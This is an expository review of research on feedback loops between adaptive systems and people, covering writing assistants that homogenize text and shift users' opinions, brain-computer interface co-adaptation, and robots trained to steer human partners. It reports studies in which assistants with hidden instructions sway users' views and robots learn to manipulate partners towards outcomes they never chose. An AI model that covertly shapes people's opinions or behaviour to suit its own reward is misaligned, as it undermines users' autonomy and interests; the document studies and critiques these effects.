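| Average similarity to other essays on the topic (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct key points, as a share of all key points | 94% | 93% | 88% |
| Suggestions accepted | – | 71% | 70% |
| Share of the text from the model | – | 36% | 32% |

InstructGPT made the essays about 8% more similar. GPT-3 had no statistically significant effect, although it contributed slightly more of the text. Padmakumar and He found that InstructGPT's suggestions were less varied, while the passages people typed themselves were as diverse as before. They point to earlier findings that training on human feedback narrows the range of a model's output. But the experiment compared only one model trained on human feedback with one that wasn't, so it can't prove that the feedback caused the difference.

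Each writer may still benefit from the suggestions. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Evaluators judged the resulting stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable than those of people who worked alone, and the gain was largest for less creative writers. But the stories with AI ideas resembled one another more. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, since each writer has a good reason to accept ideas that make the stories as a whole less varied.

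Suggestions can also make one group's writing more like another's. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about their own cultures, with and without suggestions. The suggestions led Indian participants to adopt Western writing styles, changing their writing more than the Americans', and saved them less effort.

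If all companies' models made similar suggestions, switching to a different assistant wouldn't restore much variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models give very similar answers even to open-ended requests. Its best-known example is that answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into just two clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined that example with several methods, none of which supported the two-cluster description.

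Schaeffer and colleagues also object that the original study judged similarity against answers to unrelated requests. Two metaphors about time will look alike next to a paragraph about tax, whoever wrote them. They attribute much of the reported similarity to the answers responding to the same request, though part of the effect remained under a stricter comparison. They don't claim to have settled whether the hivemind exists.

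In other studies, a model rewrites whole texts. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts and found that rewriting kept the core content but reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21–50%. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) examined the traces that an author's first language leaves in English abstracts. It found that rewriting weakened those traces by more than they differed between abstracts from before and after language models arrived. The paper calls the rewriting result an upper bound, since real authors use these tools selectively, if at all.

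The evidence for homogenization is therefore fairly strong when people share one narrow assistant, but weaker for language models in general. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), which covers 44 years of papers from a computing conference, describes the controlled experiments as "partial support" for homogenization.

### Opinions in the text and in the writer

A language model's suggestions can supply opinions as well as wording. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the others used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

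People using the assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, and only 11.5% came entirely from the assistant, so they weren't simply accepting suggestions to finish and get paid. The assistant did have more influence on people who wrote quickly. On a scale from −1 to 1, it shifted the opinions in the text by 0.38 for people who finished in under 160 seconds, and by 0.20 for those who took four to six minutes.

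Later in the same session, people gave their own views in a survey. Of those whose assistant had praised social media, 45% said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The two shifts were 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, which statisticians would usually call small. Most people considered the suggestions balanced and reasonable.

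For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of their writing sessions. The suggestions appeared when a writer paused for a second or two, often to plan the next sentence. One participant said, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Many then considered only whether they agreed with the suggestion. A participant who had meant to write mostly about the positives of social media accepted several criticisms of it because they "weren't wrong".

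That standard is much weaker than "this is what I wanted to say". A person may agree with dozens of statements about social media but have room for only five in the essay, so whoever proposes the statements has a good deal of influence over it. The participants still felt in control because they could always delete a sentence later.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, sorting the text into 20 topics such as mental health. People who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, even after the researchers accounted for suggested text that people had directly accepted. Some of this association may reflect the writer's influence on the suggestions, because the assistant continues whatever the writer has started. For example, someone who begins by writing about her teenager's anxiety will see more suggestions about mental health.

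Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two newer experiments, published in March 2026, that extend the result to more contentious issues. Over 2,500 participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. On a five-point scale, those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position than those who didn't. The shift also appeared among people who accepted no suggestions, so the usual record of accepted suggestions wouldn't show it. A disclaimer that AI can make mistakes didn't prevent the shift.

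Researchers told these assistants which side to take. The experiments therefore show how a biased assistant can affect its users, but they did not test whether an assistant would develop such a bias by learning from its users.

### After the assistant is off

An opinion survey a few minutes later is a weak test of whether a change lasts. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) followed 61 college students for longer. One group used ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days, and the other worked without it. The first group was more creative with ChatGPT, but when its members worked without it on day 7 and day 30, their creativity was back to its original level. Their ideas were still unusually similar to one another's.

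*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) found something similar over a shorter period. In its test of divergent thinking, which asks for many different ideas, people who had received strategies from a language model produced less varied sets of ideas both while using the model and afterward. A strategy could plausibly outlast the session, since people can reuse a method more easily than a sentence. Two experiments on idea generation, one with only 61 people, are still weak evidence about how people write in general.

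Unaided writing can also get worse without becoming more uniform. In *Borrowed or kept?*, participants wrote one essay without help, then worked in one of three ways, then wrote unaided again. On a seven-point scale, the quality of their essays changed as follows:

| What people did in between | Change in unaided quality |
|---|---|
| Wrote without AI | −0.02 |
| Produced their own ideas, with AI assistance | +0.17 |
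| Relied on AI | −0.49 |

Those who relied on AI had mostly skipped a round of practice, which could explain part of their decline. The analysis also left out 241 of the 900 people who entered the trial, and it measured only the next essay.

Researchers can look for lasting effects in a much larger population by studying spoken language. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) identified words that ChatGPT uses more often than people do, such as "delve", by comparing human texts with versions that the model had edited. The researchers then tracked these words through 1,407,131 podcast episodes and compared each with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words whose combined frequency had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. If "delve" rises above its control after the release, ChatGPT is a likely cause.

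The study reports a measurable influence on speech, which is probably the most striking evidence that a model's habits can spread beyond the texts people write with it. But some podcasters read from scripts, and if ChatGPT helped write a script, the speech is still text written with the model. Other podcasters may have picked up the word from colleagues. The data describe how often a population uses a word, so they can't show that any particular speaker learned it from an assistant.

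Of the three effects, persistence has the weakest support, and it is the one that would amount to a preference shift in the writer.

### Who gains, and what preserves variety

The writers who gain most from suggestions are often those who find writing hardest. Slower typists in the caption experiment gained more speed than faster ones, and the less creative writers in Doshi and Hauser's study improved the most. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), an experiment on gender bias in suggested text, notes that people's proficiency in English can affect how much they rely on English suggestions. The people an assistant helps most may therefore also be those whose writing it changes most. A scientist might want to remove the traces of her first language from a journal article but keep them in a memoir.

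Several experiments may overstate the problem. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) points out that paid participants may take the first suggestion just to finish quickly, whereas a novelist or a job applicant has reasons to stand out. In the social media experiment, hasty writers shifted more, which supports this objection. But writers who took their time also shifted, so haste can't be the whole explanation. Experiments could also understate the problem. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) observes that most of them leave a person in charge of the text, while some newer arrangements leave most of the work to AI.

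The choice of model and the wording of its instructions both affect diversity. GPT-3 produced no significant homogenization in Padmakumar and He's experiment, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that different prompts reliably raised the measured diversity of models' answers. More varied answers give writers more to choose from, but they might all still pick the same one.

Changing when suggestions appear is less promising, at least in the form that Arnold and colleagues tested. Hiding low-confidence suggestions reduced the number of predictable words but brought back few, if any, of the unpredictable ones, and it produced the shortest captions of all. A more drastic change is to have people write down their own ideas first. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the death-penalty experiments, told Science News that he does this himself. *Borrowed or kept?* reports a small gain in quality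 for people who had to produce their own ideas, which is encouraging but isn't evidence about variety.

*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) compares a single general assistant with a pair of specialized ones, on the theory that a pair might expose writers to more possibilities, with the caveat that extra assistants may distract people.

### When accepted text becomes training data

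The effects described so far can occur even if the model never changes. If a company retrains its model on text that people wrote with its suggestions, the model's own tendencies enter its training data. Padmakumar and He warn of a feedback loop in which future models learn from homogenized text and reproduce that homogeneity. A small version of this loop may already exist on some phones, since Arnold and colleagues mention keyboards that adapt their predictions to the owner's past writing.

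How far the loop goes depends on what the company records. Suppose 60% of writers would naturally choose "great" and 40% "superb". Writers always accept a suggestion that matches the word they had in mind, and a quarter of those who had the other word in mind accept it too. The company retrains the model once a month.

| What the keyboard suggests | What the company trains on | Share of "great" the model learns |
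|---|---|---|
| Each word as often as the model predicts it | Everything people write | Stays at 60% |
| Always the likelier word | Everything people write | Rises to 70% and stops |
| Each word as often as the model predicts it | Only accepted suggestions | 66%, 71%, 76%, and on towards 100% |

In the second row, the keyboard changes the word choice of a quarter of the people who would have written "superb", and the model settles at a performatively stable point. In the third row, 70% of people accept "great" when they see it, but only 55% accept "superb". "Great" is therefore overrepresented among the accepted suggestions, which makes the model suggest it more often the next month. The model drifts towards suggesting only "great", even though 40% of writers still prefer "superb".

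If people also grew to like whatever they had written the month before, the second row would continue past 70% to 78%, then 83%, and eventually approach 100%. How much damage this kind of retraining could do therefore depends on whether the effects of suggestions persist in the writer, which is the question with the least evidence.

Research on judging faces suggests that people can adopt a model's bias. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which participants judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and the interaction increased their bias. Judging faces isn't writing, but the result makes the assumption about changing tastes more plausible.

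Using acceptance to measure success can also do harm, even if nobody trains on it directly. In the example, a keyboard that always suggests "great" has an acceptance rate of 70%, and one that offers both words in proportion has a rate of 64%. An engineer who ran an A/B test and kept the version with more acceptances would choose the keyboard that always suggests "great". If half of the mismatched writers gave in instead of a quarter, its acceptance rate would rise to 80%, and the keyboard would seem better even though the only change was that people had become less particular about their words.

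The acceptance rate would not have revealed the difference between GPT-3 and InstructGPT either. Writers accepted 71% of one model's suggestions and 70% of the other's, but only InstructGPT made their essays significantly more alike. To detect that, a company has to compare different people's texts. It could also hide suggestions at random for a small share of messages and use those messages to check or train its model. Those messages would show what people write without help, including any habits they had already picked up from the assistant.

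## Decoders and users that learn together

A brain-computer interface lets a person control a device, such as a cursor or a robotic arm, through electrodes that record brain activity. Like a keyboard that retrains on its owner's messages, it learns from signals it has helped to shape. But its user, who may be paralysed, usually wants it to interpret her brain activity, and may be happy to change her habits to make that easier.

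The interface forms a loop:

1. The user intends a movement, such as moving the cursor to the right.
2. Electrodes record how often nearby neurons fire.
3. The decoder, the part of the interface that turns the user's signals into commands, converts this activity into a cursor movement.
4. The user sees where the cursor goes and adjusts her next attempt.

Researchers call it co-adaptation when the user and the decoder both adjust to each other at the same time.

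### Why the signals change

Engineers fit a decoder to recordings, and the first recordings usually come from someone who isn't controlling anything yet. Jarosiewicz, Masse and colleagues write in *Advantages of closed-loop calibration in intracortical brain-computer interfaces for people with tetraplegia* that the typical method was to have people imagine controlling a cursor that was moving by itself.

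Suppose the resulting decoder sends the cursor 10° left of where the user intends. She soon learns to aim 10° right. She now produces the brain activity that used to mean "slightly right" when she wants to go straight ahead, so the original recordings no longer match how she controls the cursor. If the engineers fit a new decoder to new recordings, she may adjust again. *Data-Driven Transducer Design and Identification for Internally-Paced Motor Brain Computer Interfaces* describes this cycle, in which users gradually adapt their brain patterns to an imperfect decoder and engineers may have to refit it several times.

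This is performative prediction, since each decoder brings about its own data, and the refitting ends only if it reaches a performatively stable decoder.

Signals can also change for reasons that have little to do with the decoder's mistakes. Many neurons in the brain's movement areas fire most for movement in one direction, called their preferred direction. *Neuroplasticity of the Sensorimotor Cortex during Learning* reports that many of these preferred directions shifted when monkeys went from moving a cursor by hand to moving it by brain activity alone, possibly because the arm had stopped moving and the sensations from it no longer matched the cursor's movement.

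### What users can learn

In the simplest arrangement, the decoder stays fixed and only the user adapts. Lebedev (2017), in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, discusses an experiment by Ganguly and Carmena in which monkeys used the same decoder for several weeks. The activity of the 10 to 15 neurons that controlled the cursor changed and then settled into a stable pattern that gave accurate control. The monkeys even learned to use decoders in which the researchers had randomly shuffled the neurons' weights.

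Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) found in *Neural constraints on learning* that some decoders are much harder to learn than others. They recorded from 85 to 91 electrodes in each of two monkeys. Neurons don't vary independently, because many share inputs or inhibit one another. Each day, the researchers identified ten patterns of joint activity that captured most of this shared variation. They gave the monkey an easy decoder based on those patterns and later replaced it with one of two kinds of harder decoder.

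The first kind of decoder kept the usual patterns of neural activity but changed where each one sent the cursor. The second required new patterns. For example, if two neurons normally fire together, the second kind might move the cursor right only when one fires and the other doesn't.

The monkeys had 400 to 600 attempts with each new decoder. They generally regained good control in the 42 sessions with the first kind, but their control mostly stayed poor in the 54 sessions with the second, and they didn't get better at learning such decoders during the study. The two kinds were equally hard to use at first and required similar changes in individual neurons' preferred directions, so neither factor explains the difference.

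When the original decoder was restored, performance dipped briefly after the first kind but not after the second. The brief dip suggests that the monkeys had learned something and could quickly unlearn it.

A decoder can therefore pull its user's brain activity only in some directions, at least within a few hours. Sadtler and colleagues suggest that practice over several days might overcome this limit, which would help explain how Ganguly and Carmena's monkeys managed to use shuffled decoders.

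### Two learners correcting the same error

If the decoder adapts too, the user has less to learn, but the two learners can interfere with each other. Suppose the cursor is off by 20°. After each attempt, the user corrects a fraction *a* of the error and the decoder corrects a fraction *b*, so the next error is (1 − *a* − *b*) times the last one.

| User corrects | Decoder corrects | Error on successive attempts | User's total change |
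|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20°, 0°, 0°, 0° | 20° |
| 10% | 40% | 20°, 10°, 5°, 2.5° | 4° in the end |
| 100% | 100% | 20°, −20°, 20°, −20° | Never settles |

In the last row, either learner alone would have corrected the error at once. Because both correct all of it, the cursor overshoots and swings from side to side forever. A 2023 review, *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, reports that more elaborate models can also become unstable if the learning rates of the user and the algorithm don't match.

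The first two rows both end with an accurate cursor, but the user changes five times as much in one as in the other.

### Adjusting the decoder during use

Orsborn and colleagues (2014) tested co-adaptation on two monkeys in *Closed-loop decoder adaptation shapes neural plasticity for skillful neuroprosthetic control*. The monkeys moved a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets, using the same decoder for days or weeks with occasional adjustments.

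To adjust the decoder, the algorithm assumed that the monkey always wanted to go straight to the target. It took the cursor's recorded movements, rotated them towards the target, and estimated which decoder settings would best link these corrected movements to the monkey's brain activity. For one monkey, it then moved the old settings part of the way towards the new ones:

new setting = *α* × estimate + (1 − *α*) × old setting

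The decoder never changes when *α* is 0 and moves a quarter of the way at each update when *α* is 0.25. The first day's adjustment usually took 5 to 15 minutes. Later adjustments took 3 to 5 minutes, and the researchers made them only when performance had dropped noticeably or an electrode had stopped picking up a neuron.

The assumption about straight lines was reasonable because the researchers had set the targets. In everyday life, a user might want to steer around something, and the algorithm would treat her detour as an error and learn to remove it.

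Orsborn and colleagues found that the monkeys' control continued to improve after the adjustments stopped. When the researchers instead fitted a new decoder every day, the monkeys could reach high success rates, but their movements didn't become more accurate over time. This suggests that people need a fairly stable decoder to get better at using it. The comparison isn't perfect, because the new decoders also used different sets of neurons, so the monkeys faced abrupt changes as well as frequent ones.

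Neurons changed their preferred directions mainly where the initial decoder had got those directions wrong, so the decoder's mistakes influenced which neurons changed. The new skill was also fairly robust. Pressing on a force sensor with one arm while controlling the cursor disrupted the monkeys' performance, but they improved with practice, and their ordinary cursor control didn't suffer.

Changing signals are a problem for human users too. A 2026 review, *Closed-Loop Neuroprosthetics*, concludes that recalibrating during use improves long-term performance and restores control after the signals drift, without interrupting the user. In *Flexible regulation of representations on a drifting manifold*, Natraj, Seko and colleagues used electrodes on the surface of the human brain and found that the differences between the activity patterns for simple imagined movements were remarkably stable.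 This is encouraging, because a user whose patterns began to merge would have fewer distinct commands available.

### Control by fewer neurons

A decoder that helps its user may also change how the brain divides the task among neurons. In her dissertation, *Sensorimotor Perturbations to Study Neural Computations of Motor Learning*, Rajeswaran (2026) reanalysed ten series of sessions with the two monkeys and their adaptive decoders. She measured how well each recorded unit (one or more neurons) predicted which target the monkey was reaching for, then added the units to a statistical model from best to worst. She counted how many units it took to reach 80% of each day's highest accuracy, on a scale adjusted for overall performance.

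By the end of a series, it took a smaller share of the units than at the start. This didn't happen in two series from other monkeys with fixed decoders, or when monkeys moved their arms normally. The contrast with fixed decoders is suggestive, but there were only two such series, and they used different animals and a different kind of decoder.

Rajeswaran therefore also trained simulated neural networks that started out identical, some with a fixed decoder and some with an adaptive one. The simulations support the idea that decoder adaptation contributes directly to the concentration. Networks with *α* at 0.5 ended up performing worse than those with weaker adaptation, probably because the decoder was learning to head towards the target while the task also required stopping there.

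The monkeys still reached for all eight targets, and more successfully than before, so relying on fewer neurons doesn't necessarily narrow a user's behaviour. The likelier drawback is that a user who depends on a handful of neurons would lose more control if an electrode stopped picking one of them up.

### An interface that doesn't know the task

The decoders described so far learned using a known target. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) set out to train an interface without knowing what its user is trying to do. The title refers to a thought experiment about an extraterrestrial who wants something from us but speaks a language we don't understand.

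Their proposal is to reward the interface for the mutual information between the user's command *x* and the change that follows, from a state *s* to a next state *s′*:

reward = *H*(*x*) − *H*(*x* | *s*, *s′*)

*H*(*x*) is the entropy of the commands, which is high if the user gives many different ones about equally often. *H*(*x* | *s*, *s′*) is the uncertainty remaining about the command to someone who has seen what happened before and after it. The interface therefore scores well if the user gives varied commands and each has a recognizable effect.

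Reddy and colleagues derive this reward by adding two terms:

- **Intuitiveness:** *H*(*x*) − *H*(*x* | *s*), or how much the current state reveals about the command the user will give.
- **Control:** *H*(*x* | *s*) − *H*(*x* | *s*, *s′*), or how much more the next state reveals about the command. This is closely related to effective empowerment, the mutual information between the actions a person actually takes and later states.

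They include the first term because control alone isn't enough. A keyboard with scrambled keys still lets its user type every letter, but few people would want it. Their main assumption is that people give noisier commands when an interface is unintuitive, because they get confused or try things at random.

The reward includes the entropy of the user's commands, *H*(*x*), as well as a penalty for noisy commands, *H*(*x* | *s*). Reddy and colleagues warn that with the penalty alone, an interface could reduce the noise to zero by frustrating the user until she always gives the same command, whatever she wants. With *H*(*x*) included, the interface gets no reward for this, because a user who only ever gives one command has a command entropy of zero.

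The two terms interact. Suppose a game shows one of four signals at random, and each signal requires a different command.

| User and interface | Intuitiveness | Control | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right command each time; all four work | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Gives random commands; all four work | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Gives random commands; none has any effect | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
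| Always gives the same command | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The interface earns the same reward from the skilled user as from the one pressing buttons at random, because the noise *H*(*x* | *s*) lowers the first term of the reward and raises the second by the same amount. If every command has its own distinct effect, the reward is *H*(*x*), and the interface would earn slightly more from a confused typist who hits all the keys equally often than from someone typing English.

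The formula therefore can't guarantee an intuitive interface, and any tendency to produce one must have another source. Confused users may end up where their commands no longer matter. In the mouse experiment below, for example, some got stuck at the edge of the screen, where different commands can have the same effect. The estimate may also favour regular behaviour, because a small neural network computes it from limited data and would probably detect a simple relationship more easily than a messy one.

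### How well the reward matched success

Reddy and colleagues first applied their score to more than 540,000 time steps from four earlier studies. People in these studies typed by looking at buttons, used their gaze to steer a simulated robotic arm towards a switch or a bottle, or played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The researchers knew how well each person had done, so they could check whether better interfaces scored higher.

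The average rank correlation was 0.43, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The score predicted success in four of the five datasets. In all five, people did best with the type of interface that had the highest average score. That makes the score useful for choosing between a few interfaces, but with a correlation of 0.43, an interface can easily score well and still work badly for its user.

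One set of Lunar Lander data at first gave a strong negative correlation. The assistant in that data prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, which reduced the player's influence over the next moment, so the assistant scored badly. But a player who hasn't crashed can still decide where to land. When the researchers instead measured influence over the state at the end of the game, the correlation became positive.

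The researchers consider this the main limit on the method's generality, because someone has to know in advance how far ahead the user wants to have influence. They noticed the problem because they had the players' true results. An engineer using the method as intended, without knowing the task, would not have those results and might unknowingly train an assistant to let people crash.

In the second experiment, 12 people used a mouse to move a cursor to random targets. The interface rotated their commands, and its only task was to choose the angle. It started with a random angle. In each of up to 30 rounds, it let the person make ten attempts, estimated the reward, and used the results so far to pick the next angle. Training took less than half an hour.

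People reached the targets much faster with the trained interfaces than with random ones. Across people and interfaces, the correlation between the reward and success was 0.87. Training tended to settle on an angle close to either 0°, which is a normal mouse, or 180°, which moves the cursor the opposite way. Participants said that a reversed mouse was fairly easy to handle and that rotations near 90° were the hardest.

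With the reversed mouse, co-adaptation left part of the work to users, who learned the rule the interface had arrived at. A designer would have chosen the normal mouse from the start, but there is no such obvious choice for unfamiliar signals such as brain activity. Participants clearly agreed that the trained system had improved over time. They also rated their sense of control higher than with random interfaces (4.92 against 4.08 out of 7), but with so few people the difference wasn't statistically significant.

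Finally, the first author played Lunar Lander with hand gestures. The interface turned the distances between his thumb and four fingertips into engine commands. After 200 games, he usually avoided crashing and occasionally landed. The final interface couldn't fire the left thruster without also firing the main engine. He worked around this by alternating between gestures, which was fine for descending, but a player who wanted to drift sideways at a constant height might have missed being able to fire the left thruster alone.

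### When being easy to decode helps

Co-adaptation helps a user when she chooses the goal and the machine's success depends on reaching it. Like a practised typist, a user who learns to give clearer signals gains control over the cursor and can still decide where it goes. She differs from someone working beside a robot that is rewarded when its partner's behaviour stays stable, because she asked to have her signals decoded.

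Even so, a willing user may give up things that the machine handles badly. Suppose a man uses a brain-controlled wheelchair to visit eight rooms equally often. For six of them, it takes him to the right room 95% of the time, but for the other two, only 50% of the time. He gets tired of ending up in the wrong room and stops asking for those two.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trips | 84% | 95% |
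| Rooms he asks for | 8 | 6 |
| Entropy of his requests | 3 bits | 2.58 bits |

An engineer who tracked only the success rate would conclude that the system had improved. To see the loss, the engineer would also have to track how many different rooms the user requests and the entropy of those requests. Both could fall simply because he no longer wanted to visit the two rooms, so someone would have to ask him. His carers could check whether the decoder had improved by asking him to try all eight rooms again. If the success rate went back to 84%, neither he nor the decoder had got better at the difficult rooms.

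The experiments on monkeys and mouse users couldn't have detected this kind of loss, because the researchers chose every target and switching to an easier one would have counted as a failure. People at home choose their own goals and can switch to easier ones and still succeed, so a study of everyday use would need to record what they try to do as well as how often they succeed.

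## Robots trained to influence their human partner

Much like a decoder whose user adapts to it, a robot that works with people is learning about someone who is also learning, so its data from last week may not describe how that person behaves now. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to slow the driver behind it before roadworks. At first she brakes whenever the car does. After the car has braked for no apparent reason, she drives around it, so braking no longer slows her down.

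The robot could try to predict how its partner will change, or it could get the partner to stop changing.

### Predicting a partner's next strategy

Xie and colleagues divide time into rounds, such as one drive or one shot in a game. The partner follows one strategy during a round and may switch between rounds, depending on what the robot did. The robot never sees the strategy itself, so it learns as follows:

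1. A neural network turns the record of the last round into a short list of numbers, which serves as a guess at the partner's next strategy.
2. A second network uses these numbers to predict what the robot will experience in the next round, including its rewards. Training both networks on this task makes the numbers capture whatever it is about the partner that affects the robot.
3. The robot chooses its actions in light of the guess.
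4. Reinforcement learning trains it to maximize its total reward over many rounds.

The last step leads the robot to influence its partner, although it gets no extra reward for doing so. The robot's actions in one round affect the partner's strategy in the next, and some of those strategies lead to more reward for the robot than others.

In one simulation, the robot chases a hidden target on a circle. After each round the target moves about 11°, clockwise if the robot ended inside the circle and anticlockwise if it ended outside. A robot that counts only the current round's reward heads straight for the target. A robot that also counts the reward from later rounds deliberately stops short or goes too far, which keeps the target moving back and forth near the robot's starting point, where it is easy to reach.

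The researchers also had two robot arms play air hockey. The striker always aimed away from the spot where the other robot had last blocked. A standard learner with no model of the striker blocked 44% of shots by the end of training, and the full method blocked 91%. The blocking robot also got a bonus for blocks on the left, and it manipulated the striker into shooting left 41% of the time. The striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row, so at most 50% of its shots could have gone left.

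There is much less evidence from people. When one expert player took 40 shots against a version that predicted his strategy without trying to influence it, the robot blocked 29, compared with 18 for the standard learner. Xie and colleagues had meant to test the full method on people too, but with that method the robot had learned to block with the edges of its paddle and failed too often against imperfect human shots.

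### A reward for a partner who stays the same

In *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021) reward the robot directly for having a steadier partner. They argue that learning how a partner's strategy changes can take too many rounds to be practical. In volleyball, if one player always steps back when a ball falls between her and a teammate, the teammate knows to take it and neither has to keep guessing.

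Their *stability reward* compares the robot's estimates of the partner's strategy *z* in consecutive rounds:

R_stable = −*d*(*z*ʲ, *z*ʲ⁻¹)

Here *j* is the number of the round and *d* is a measure of distance. In most of the experiments, the robot sorts strategies into separate categories, so the reward is 0 if the category stays the same and −1 if it changes. The robot then maximizes a weighted average:

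R_total = (1 − β) × R_task + β × R_stable

β ranges from 0, where the robot is trained only to do its task, to 1, where it is trained only to keep its partner the same. Wang and colleagues generally used 0.5.

They tested the method in seven simulated tasks, four of which were versions of the circle game:

| Task | What the robot has to do | What makes the partner keep its strategy |
|---|---|---|
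| Circle | Get close to a hidden partner | The robot ends the round outside the circle |
| Driving | Overtake a slower car | The robot passes on the left, early enough for the other driver to react |
| Robot arm | Reach the spot on a table that the partner has chosen | The robot ends with its arm raised |
| Speaker and listener | Reach a goal that the partner names in an unknown code | The robot goes near the partner |

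The robot earned about as much task reward as one that was told the partner's true strategy, and clearly more than one using Xie and colleagues' method. In the driving task, only the robot trained with the new method learned to avoid every collision. In the speaker task, it outperformed the robot that knew the strategy, because a fixed code is easier to learn than a changing one. It learned to make the necessary detour after about 250 rounds. The robot using Xie and colleagues' method found the detour at around round 1,250 but soon abandoned it because it lowered the task reward. Like the recommender that learned user tampering, the robot must get worse results at first, and the stability reward makes up for them.

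Every partner in the experiments was a short script, and every script included an action the robot could take to keep the partner's behavior from changing. The experiments therefore show that the reward makes a robot find such an action when one exists, but they can't show that one exists for human partners.

The reward also doesn't measure predictability. Imagine a robot that fetches ingredients for a cook who knows three dishes:

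| The cook's habit | Could the robot predict tonight's dish? | Average stability reward |
|---|---|---|
| The same dish every night | Yes | 0 |
| Three dishes in strict rotation | Yes | −1 |
| One of the three at random | No | −0.67 |

The cook with a rotation is perfectly predictable, yet she earns the robot the lowest reward of the three. The formula gives a higher reward for repetition, so it would discourage even variety the robot could easily handle.

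It can do this even when doing so lowers its task reward. Say the robot earns a task reward of 0.8 a night with the cook who chooses at random. It could keep her to one dish by leaving the other ingredients out of reach, but the extra work would reduce its task reward to 0.7. It would let her choose if task reward were all that counted. With β at 0.5, letting her choose is worth 0.07 and restricting her is worth 0.35. Restricting her scores higher whenever β is above about 0.13. In Wang and colleagues' three-goal circle game, the best results came from β values between 0.4 and 0.8.

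Wang and colleagues see stability as a means to the task. They accept that a robot with an accurate model of its partner should simply steer for long-term reward, and they suggest reducing β during training. That would help the cook only partly, because a robot that had spent its training on one dish would have had little practice with the other two. They also note that stabilizing shouldn't reduce task reward in the long run if the partner settles on a strategy that gives the robot at least as much reward as any other. But the robot's reward may leave out things the partner cares about.

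### Trying it on people

People react to a robot in different ways, and one person's reactions may change from day to day. *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) dealt with this by having the robot use several past rounds instead of one to work out which kind of partner it had. When the robot was paired with someone new, it relearned how that person reacted but kept the behaviours it had already learned.

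In their experiment, a robot arm pushed four coloured blocks towards a person, some closer than others, and the person stacked them into a tower. The robot had a target tower, one of 24 possible orders, and the researchers never told participants what it was. Each of the 18 participants built 35 towers. With the new method, the robot learned to space out the blocks so that people tended to build its target. With Wang and colleagues' method, the robot often left all four blocks at a similar distance, people stacked them more or less at random, and the robot's reward fluctuated.

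So a robot can steer people to a result they know nothing about. However, the researchers had told participants how to respond to the blocks, for instance by building from the top down, and participants had no reason to prefer one tower over another. Also, only three people tested each combination of method and instruction.

The follow-up, *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022), gave people more freedom. In a game of tag, 22 people hid around a circle while a robot learned from scratch to find them, over a total of 15,000 rounds. It caught them 37% more often than Xie and colleagues' method did. The robot started each round in the upper half of the circle, where people were easier to reach, and by the end they were hiding there significantly more often than people who played against the older method. This is better evidence of influence than the towers,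 because these people were trying to get away from the robot. However, they could move at most a quarter of the way round the circle at a time, which made a pattern harder to escape.

A second experiment produced no clear sign of influence. Eleven people each chose one of five blocks, and the robot tried to choose the same one. It got a bonus if they picked the block on their right, which was the easiest for it to grab. The new method matched people's choices more often than the old one, but people picked one of the two end blocks 41% of the time, close to the 40% expected by chance. The researchers had asked them to choose a pattern and stick to it, which left the robot little opportunity to influence their choices.

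Parekh and Losey left out Wang and colleagues' method, partly because it drives people towards constant strategies and these tasks required changing ones.

### Learning influence from recordings

These robots learned by interacting with partners, which can be slow or unsafe with people. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent entirely on recordings of pairs of people playing a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game about cooking soup together.

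The agent learned tricks that nobody in the recordings had used. In one task, soup earned double if the human partner delivered it. Some recordings showed a player putting a plate on a counter, and others showed a player picking up a nearby plate. The agent learned to combine the two by leaving a plate next to its partner, who then dropped an onion to serve the soup.

In another task, tomato soup earned double. The agent stood between its partner and the onions until the partner went for tomatoes, and then returned to its own work. To check that the gains came from changing people's behavior, Hong and colleagues also paired their agents with a script that always fetched onions. All the methods did about equally well with the script, so this agent's advantage with 10 real players depended on a partner who could change.

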